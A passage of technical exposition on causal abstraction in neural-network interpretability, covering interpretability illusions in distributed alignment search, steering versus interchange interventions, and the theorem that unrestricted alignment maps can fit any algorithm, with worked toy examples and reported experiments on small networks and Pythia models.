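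A small example shows how this works. Let x be 1 if a concept is True and −1 if it is False. A layer has three neurons:

h₁ = x  
h₂ = 0  
h₃ = x

The network outputs True if 2·h₂ + h₃ is above 0. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is inactive for every input in the task, so the network uses only h₃ to solve the task.

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the first two neurons. The base is False and the source is True. Their activation vectors, (−1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1), have different components along v because h₁ differs. To swap this feature, we add (1, 1, 0) to the base, which also changes h₂.

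| Taken from the source | Activation vector | 2·h₂ + h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | False |
| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | False |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | False |
| Component along v | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | True |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | True |

Swapping either h₁ or h₂ has no effect on the output, but swapping the component along v makes it True. The reverse swap, from a False source into a True base, makes it False. Both v and h₃ therefore have an IIA of 100 per cent, although only h₃ takes part in the network's normal computation.

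Training may even favour a misleading direction, because DAS looks for swaps that make the network confident in the predicted answer. Suppose the confidence in True grows with 2·h₂ + h₃. Swapping h₃ raises this sum to 1. Swapping along the best single direction, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), raises it to 3.16, but that direction mixes all three neurons and sets h₂ to 1.26, a value it never has during the task.

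Requiring an exact, reversible translation doesn't prevent the illusion. Any direction can be one row of an orthogonal matrix, so v can be a feature in a translation that loses no information. Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion also affects subspaces of more than one dimension, and report an example in the indirect object task.

### When a sensible feature counts as an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their features. They still credit the original paper with moving the field forward.

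The AND network from earlier shows how a sensible explanation might qualify. Its features are x₁ and x₂, and it outputs 1 if they add up to 2. Suppose we test only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). For both, x₁ + x₂ is 1, so the component along the sum is inactive in the sense that it never varies. The component along the difference, x₁ − x₂, varies but has no effect on the output.

The direction for x₂ is an equal combination of these two components:

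(0, 1) = ½·(1, 1) + ½·(−1, 1)

It therefore has the structure of an illusion. Yet copying x₂ from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), and the network correctly outputs 1. We know from the network's formulas that x₂ is the right feature.

The apparent problem disappears if we test all four inputs, because their sums are 0, 1 and 2. In the three-neuron network, more inputs from the same task wouldn't help, because h₂ is always 0. So whether a component is inactive depends on the inputs we try, and we can't tell from the decomposition alone whether a feature is spurious.

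I don't think either paper settles how often real DAS features have this problem. The three-neuron example proves that a feature can have it despite a perfect IIA, and the AND example shows that the proposed diagnosis can reject a correct feature.

### Activations the network never produces

In the three-neuron example, swapping along v gives the activation vector (0, 1, −1), which no input to the task produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant and colleagues, 2025) investigated how common such departures from the network's normal activations are with DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patching along the average difference between two groups of activations.

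Grant and colleagues compared the edited activation vectors with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. Two samples of natural activations also differ slightly, so the researchers used the distance between such samples as a baseline. The distance between the edited and natural activations was larger than this baseline, which can happen even when a method predicts the model's behaviour accurately.

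The main argument for interchange interventions is that they insert only values that some input produces. However, combining the swapped features with the rest of the base can create a combination that no input produces. For example, if a network only ever produces the feature pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), a swap can still create (1, 1).

Distance from natural activations is a reason to investigate a feature further, for example by testing its components separately, but it doesn't prove that the feature is wrong, because an unusual combination is not always a problem. In the AND network, (1, 1) is the normal response to an input that we may have left out of the test. In the three-neuron network, by contrast, the swap activates a neuron that the task never uses.

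### Two inputs that are always equal

Tests can mislead even when they use only natural activations. The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs that always have the same value. The model uses only one of them, but a causal abstraction can represent the other as the cause of the output.

For example, suppose a hidden variable A copies the first input, x₁, and the output copies A. The second input, x₂, has no effect. Our high-level model wrongly represents A as a copy of x₂.

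| Inputs | Network's output | High-level model's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

If the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two models always agree. They also agree whenever we swap A, because both copy it to the output. So the IIA is 100 per cent, and we see the mistake only when we try an input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

The same difficulty would arise in *MIB*'s multiple-choice test if the options were always lettered A to D in order. The second option would always be B, so no swap between such questions could distinguish position from letter. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by changing the letters and the position separately.

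A commenter on the post suggests stating the conditions under which an explanation holds, here that x₁ = x₂. The post's author replies that the predictions would then be correct, but the explanation would still misdescribe the mechanism. Both points seem right. We can rely on the high-level model where the condition holds, but to learn which input the network uses, we have to vary the inputs separately or examine their connections to A.

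A more general problem, raised in another comment, is that for any finite set of inputs, we can construct a second network that matches the first on all of them but differs on a new input. Without further assumptions about the network, tests on a fixed set of inputs therefore can't guarantee how it will behave on other inputs.

### Why successful steering is weaker evidence

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations and needs no source input. It directly tests whether we can control the model, but it provides weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

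The three-neuron network shows how steering and interchange interventions differ. Adding 1 to h₂ raises the sum 2·h₂ + h₃ by 2 and makes the output always True, while subtracting 1 makes it always False. Steering h₂ therefore controls the output completely, even though h₂ carries no information about the concept. An interchange intervention on h₂ has no effect, because h₂ is 0 in both the base and the source. This swap correctly shows that h₂ doesn't carry the concept, but a swap along v would still mislead us.

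In steering, we also choose the strength of the edit, whereas in a swap the source determines it. Adding 0.4 to h₂ does not change a False output, but adding 0.6 does. If we increase the strength until we see an effect, we may push the activations far outside their normal range.

An interchange intervention is harder to pass by accident than a typical steering experiment, in which researchers predict only that a certain kind of output will become more likely. In an interchange intervention, they predict a particular output for each pair of inputs, and sometimes predict that the output won't change.

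Steering may also fail to isolate a concept partly because the edit is too strong. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues set features well above their normal range, so some of the side effects might not appear if the features took values from real inputs. But strength can't fully explain why concepts are entangled, since swaps in *RAVEL* also had trouble separating a city's country from its language.

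## How flexible the translation may be

Most tests so far used rotations. When a search with rotations fails, a more flexible translation may succeed, but we then have to ask whether the success comes from the network or the translation.

### Concepts that no matrix can separate

The nested shells mentioned earlier are the clearest case for nonlinear translations. Csordás and colleagues found them in 2024 in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe the code these networks learned as a sum of vectors, one for each symbol in the sequence. Each vector's direction identifies the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position.

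A smaller version with invented numbers shows why a rotation fails here. Suppose there are two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the network adds the first symbol at full length and the second at a tenth of its length.

| Sequence | Activation vector | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | −1.1 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ is always 1.1, so the difference carries all the information about both symbols. Changing either symbol moves the activation vector along the same line, and no matrix can give the two symbols separate features. But two reversible steps can. If d is h₁ − h₂ and s is h₁ + h₂ − 1.1, the features are

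f₂ = s + g(d)  
f₁ = d − 0.1·f₂

where g is a curve that equals 1 at d = 1.1 and d = −0.9, and −1 at d = 0.9 and d = −1.1. For all four sequences, f₁ is 1 if the first symbol is A and −1 if it is B, and f₂ does the same for the second symbol. To undo the steps, we compute d = f₁ + 0.1·f₂ and then s = f₂ − g(d). Swapping one feature now always gives the activation vector of the intended sequence.

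The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. Engels and colleagues found that these models represent the weekdays as a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this representation as nonlinear, but Geiger and colleagues describe it as linear and multi-dimensional, because a rotation can turn the plane of the circle into two features that we swap together. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found that language models place numbers along a helix, and the same reasoning may apply if the helix has a subspace to itself. White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better with nonlinear probes than with linear probes that had as many parameters, but a probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations.

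According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained language model. The Othello case is another reason for caution, because the board's encoding looked nonlinear until researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs".

### A theorem about unrestricted translations

In the example with two symbols, we chose the curve g to suit the concepts we were looking for. If g were 1 for equal symbols and −1 for different ones, f₂ would record whether the symbols match, even though the activations would be the same.

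Sutter and colleagues prove how far this freedom goes. They call the translation an "alignment map" and let it be any bijection within each layer. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, and no swap ever fails. The theorem covers swaps that insert values from real runs of the network, including runs that already contain swaps in earlier layers. It assumes that:

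1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activation vectors.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer as its clear first choice. This can be a vector that no input produces.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order of computation, and a spare neuron in each layer.
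5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

### How to build the map

The proof constructs the map, and the small network that computes AND can illustrate how. The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and its four possible inputs give four different activation vectors. We will match it to an unusual algorithm for the same task. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, W, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ. It outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 and W is 0.

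We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. We then translate each input's activation vector into two features that both equal the input's number, so (1, 0) has the features (3, 3). Either feature alone identifies the input.

Next, we assign f₁ to W and leave f₂ unused. A swap takes f₁ from the source and keeps f₂ from the base. With source (0, 0) and base (1, 0), the result is (1, 3). From this pair we can identify the two inputs that went into the swap, so we can work out what the algorithm predicts.

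There are 12 such mixed pairs, and no input produces any of them, so we can choose which activation vectors they translate back into. The algorithm predicts 1 for three of them, and we send these to (5, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 7), where h₁ + h₂ is far above 1.8. We send the other nine to (−1, −1), (−2, −2) and so on. We then pair up all the remaining points of the plane in any one-to-one way, which makes the map a bijection.

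The table shows the swaps for base (1, 0).

| Source | Features after the swap | Neurons after the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (5, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (0.94, 0.34) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (6, 6) | 1 | 1 |

All 16 swaps succeed, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 per cent. But the network never computes W. We worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and wrote them into the translation.

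The general proof follows the same plan. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so every feature can have a different value for every activation vector. Each answer also has enough activation vectors. The network's output changes continuously, so if one vector produces an answer by a clear margin, every vector in a small region around it produces the same answer. That region contains more points than there are swaps. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, and the spare feature in each layer carries forward everything the algorithm has computed so far.

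Requiring the map to be smooth doesn't help much when the number of inputs is finite, because a smooth reversible map of the plane can still carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

### Whether real networks meet the assumptions

Language models and image classifiers have countable inputs, because texts consist of tokens and images consist of pixels with a limited range of values. A network that accepts arbitrary real numbers doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption of countable inputs, although a computer can represent only finitely many of those numbers.

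The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is harder to satisfy, because ReLU can erase differences. The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for hierarchical equality violates it. A pair of pentagons and a pair of squares both produce zeros in the neurons that compare the two shapes in a pair, so the shapes can't be recovered from that layer. No translation of this layer, however flexible, could match it to an algorithm that still needs the first shape.

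For transformers, Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption holds with probability 1 when the weights are random. If every weight but one is fixed, two inputs can produce the same activations only if the last weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero for a number drawn from a continuous range. There are countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair produces the same activations is also zero. The proof applies before training, assumes no rounding, and concerns a layer's activations for all tokens together. They conjecture that the result also holds for a single token. For trained models, they cite work showing that one can recover nearly all of a text from its embedding, a vector that summarises it.

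They also checked their trained network for hierarchical equality with 1.28 million random inputs and found no collisions, but some activation vectors were very close together. In the third layer, the closest pairs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for the closest pairs that disagreed on at least one. The layer still distinguishes the individual objects, but a translation has to magnify tiny differences to use them.

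Some language models can't meet the assumption about reachable outputs, because their last layer has too few dimensions to make every token in a large vocabulary the top prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. Large networks also have more than enough capacity for any algorithm a person would write down.

The last assumption is the least realistic for language models. Alpaca, for example, made mistakes on the price-range task. A network that makes mistakes can't match a correct algorithm perfectly, since swapping features between two copies of the same input leaves the wrong answer in place. But in the experiments, flexible maps could score very well even on networks that could not do the task.

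### Experiments with small networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity with the same loss as distributed alignment search (DAS). The flexible maps were RevNets, the reversible networks described earlier.

Researchers searched for the hierarchical equality algorithm in networks at different stages of training, including networks with random weights. In the first layer of a random network, with eight features for each equality, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the best of five runs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. A random network has not learned to compare anything, so most of this score must come from the map. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

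Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task has three comparisons, P, Q and R, each checking whether two vectors are equal. The answer is True if P and Q both hold or if Q and R both hold. Two algorithms always give the right answer. One computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately and then combines them with "or". The other computes "P or R" and then combines the result with Q using "and".

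Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network carry out the first algorithm in its second layer and another carry out the second algorithm. They then froze both networks and looked for both algorithms in each network. The table gives approximate IIAs.

| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Orthogonal matrix | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q, Q and R | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
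| P and Q, Q and R | The other | 0.75 | Almost the same as above |
| Q, P or R | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q, P or R | The other | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The orthogonal matrices identified the right algorithm in both cases, but the RevNets gave the wrong algorithm practically the same score as the right one. I find this more worrying than the results on random networks, because here both networks solve the task perfectly and we know which algorithm each one learned.

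The RevNets' earlier failure on the algorithm that copies the first object extended to the training data, where the IIA stayed below 55 per cent with 1.28 million examples. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, the IIA on the training data rose above 99 per cent. The map could apparently memorise a thousand swaps but not a million, which supports their explanation that it lacked capacity.

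### Experiments with language models

For a more realistic case, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence in which the first person gives should therefore change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

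They tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In each model they translated the middle layer and assigned half of its features to the variable. They trained each map on two passes through a million swaps and tested it on sentences outside the training data.

With an eight-layer RevNet, the IIA was 100 per cent for models of all four sizes with random weights. These models haven't been trained on any text and can't identify indirect objects. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training, but the map still matched the algorithm to them, less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activation vectors of small models bunch together late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract the names.

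A model can give the right answers after a swap even if it gives wrong ones before. A swap between two different sentences usually produces an activation vector that neither sentence produces by itself, and the map determines which vector this is. The map has access to information about both sentences, and it can learn which vectors make the later layers output which name. The model only has to preserve the information and respond to the vector.

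Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training and found that simpler maps worked as the model learned more. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before then. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Orthogonal matrices came close only at the end, as their IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy.

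The result held for some, but not all, of five differently initialised versions of the 410-million-parameter model. One version never learned the task. For another, the search failed to find a good map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map. They also noticed that the IIA could stay low for a long time and then jump. On the smallest random model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly. A search stopped too early could therefore miss a map that exists.

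### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only matrices, which rules out the construction for AND. Suppose some matrix made all swaps of W succeed for base (1, 0). Then taking W from either (0, 0) or (1, 1) would have to raise h₁ + h₂ above 1.8. With a matrix, a swap changes h₁ + h₂ in proportion to the difference between source and base, and the effects of separate differences add up. The difference between (0, 1) and the base is the difference for (0, 0) plus the difference for (1, 1), so taking W from (0, 1) would raise h₁ + h₂ by both amounts. The network would then output 1, but the algorithm predicts 0.

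Restricting the translation to matrices therefore makes it possible for a wrong algorithm to fail. The restriction may also fit how networks work, because the next layer usually starts by computing weighted sums and so can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. Geiger and colleagues call this a decent heuristic, and neuroscientists often rely on it when they compare brain recordings with computational models. However, some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and others too restrictive.

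The restriction would make us miss codes like the one Csordás and colleagues found, so a low score doesn't rule an algorithm out. Matrices can also overfit. Sutter and colleagues report that the IIA with orthogonal matrices was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps learned part of the task. Earlier experiments with DAS also showed that rotations can match an algorithm to a random network with a large enough hidden layer.

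Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. The same reasoning could justify other restrictions. For instance, someone who already suspects that a recurrent network uses magnitude to record position could allow only translations that separate vectors by magnitude. This family of translations is nonlinear but small, so it has little capacity to supply answers that the network doesn't encode. Choosing such a restriction requires some prior knowledge of how the network encodes features. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between biological and artificial systems, and between tasks.

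### Trading accuracy against complexity

Instead of fixing a family of maps in advance, we could try several and weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had much the same debate about probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself never computes, while a weak probe can miss a property that is there. Sutter and colleagues review several proposals from that debate:

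- Hewitt and Liang controlled for how much a probe could memorise.
- Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy at many levels of complexity instead of choosing one.
- Voita and Titov measured the length of the shortest message that describes the labels with the probe's help, so a complicated probe has to earn its cost.
- Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels.

Arora and colleagues have since applied Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction. But Sutter and colleagues say the debate about probes was never resolved, and they expect the same difficulty with translations.

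Extreme cases are easy to judge. With the 81 inputs of the hierarchical equality task, the construction from the proof needs a separate decision for each of 6,480 mixed pairs to handle swaps of just one variable. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable quantities, regardless of the number of inputs. If both maps predict the swaps, the rotation is clearly the better explanation.

The difficult cases lie in between. For the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, an orthogonal matrix comes close to a perfect score and a one-layer RevNet reaches it. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine how much extra accuracy would justify the extra layer. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against map complexity avoids this choice, and changes in the curve can be informative. The complexity needed for a good score fell during training, as we would expect if the model gradually learned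 to do computation that the map had been doing. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear result is more meaningful here, since it follows the model's performance, but say they can't justify this formally.

### New inputs and random networks

A map that contains a list of answers should fail on inputs that are not on the list. The map we built for AND, for example, would give no useful answer for a fifth input. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or use it on new inputs.

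Yet the trained maps worked on new inputs. The high scores for random language models all came from sentences outside the training data, and the equality tests used newly drawn vectors. Testing on new inputs is therefore not enough to rule out a map that is too flexible.

A harder test did distinguish the trained model from the random one. The original training and test sentences were different but shared many names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between training and testing. They could no longer find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the RevNet still had a perfect score and the orthogonal matrix a fairly high one.

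The map for the random model had apparently learned how to handle particular names. The trained model seems to represent the order of the two people the same way for all names, and a map that finds this representation doesn't need to be trained on those names. Similarly, in the transfer tests on Alpaca, an untrained model's IIA fell to zero when the prompts changed.

Random networks are a useful baseline because they show how much of the score the map can produce by itself. With familiar names, the random and the trained 410-million-parameter models both scored about 100 per cent, so the trained model's score was no evidence that it had learned the algorithm. The gap between them was large with new names, so the score there could help show whether the trained model had learned it.

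However, we can't use a random baseline to determine which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with P, Q and R, both networks had been trained to solve the task, so a comparison with a random network would not have shown that the RevNet was matching one of them to the wrong algorithm. A stricter control is to apply the same map to a network deliberately trained to use a rival algorithm. If the score is just as high, the map is too flexible to distinguish the two algorithms. This control is feasible for small tasks but expensive for large language models.

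### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues responded to the theorem in their paper on computational explanation, placing it in an old philosophical debate about when a physical system carries out a computation. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical to computational states is allowed, the claim that a system carries out a particular computation becomes trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also respect the system's parts and the causal relations between them.

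The theorem is a stronger version of the triviality argument, because its maps do respect causal relations. In the AND example, setting f₁ changes the output as the odd algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues, who define implementation in terms of translations and constructive abstraction, agree that if every translation is allowed, a network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They don't regard this as a disaster, because each such translation gives exact control over the network, at least in principle. But they hold that the claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining anything.

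Explanations have to do more than match the behaviour we have already observed, because we rarely care about that behaviour alone. Geiger and colleagues mention that we commonly want to predict what a system will do on untried inputs, predict how further training will change it, and understand its ability at a task whose limits are vague.

They illustrate this with a child who has learned hierarchical equality with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we conclude that the comparison was less general than we thought. We could not make this prediction from a translation that assigns codes to familiar inputs one at a time. Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm helps us predict new behaviour only if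 its variables correspond to something native to how the system works. As evidence that this is achievable, they cite Huang and colleagues, who used features found with linear maps to predict a model's mistakes after a change of currency.

Their account also affects how we should treat errors. Suppose a network wrongly treats one particular unequal pair as equal. Strictly speaking, it implements an algorithm that includes this exception. But it may be more useful to say that it implements the simple algorithm imperfectly and misrepresents this pair, since many philosophers hold that something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. A very flexible translation can hide the errors we would want the explanation to predict, as when a map makes a small Pythia model give correct answers to a task the model can't do.

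Their remark that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn the required maps understates the problem. RevNets did learn maps for several algorithms, including the one for indirect objects, though not for the one that copies the first object.

The reply also doesn't specify which family of maps to search. It describes what a good translation should achieve, but we can find out whether a translation generalises only by testing it on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues say that causal abstraction needs further restrictions on the maps, and that choosing those restrictions will require a better understanding of how networks learn.

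### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a strict limit on translations, more than one algorithm may still fit the network. We saw that the AND network has two exact linear descriptions, one where it keeps the two statements apart and one where it counts how many are true.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this kind of ambiguity experimentally and found that neither of two ways of explaining a network gave a unique answer. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. The second is to start with candidate algorithms and look for subspaces of the activations that match them, as DAS does. Several algorithms matched the same network under interventions, and one algorithm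 matched different subspaces.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that an unrestricted map can make an algorithm fit a network that doesn't use it. The two descriptions of the AND network raise a different problem. Both fit without an unrestricted map, and they don't contradict each other, because each can be computed from the other.

Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic response, which is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help us control it, not that it be unique. By that standard, both descriptions of the AND network are acceptable, but so is the translation built around W. It predicts the result of all 16 swaps, and since AND has only four possible inputs, there are no new ones on which it could fail. Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence for a single, precisely specified behaviour, where they find it hard to imagine what more we could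 demand of a causal explanation.
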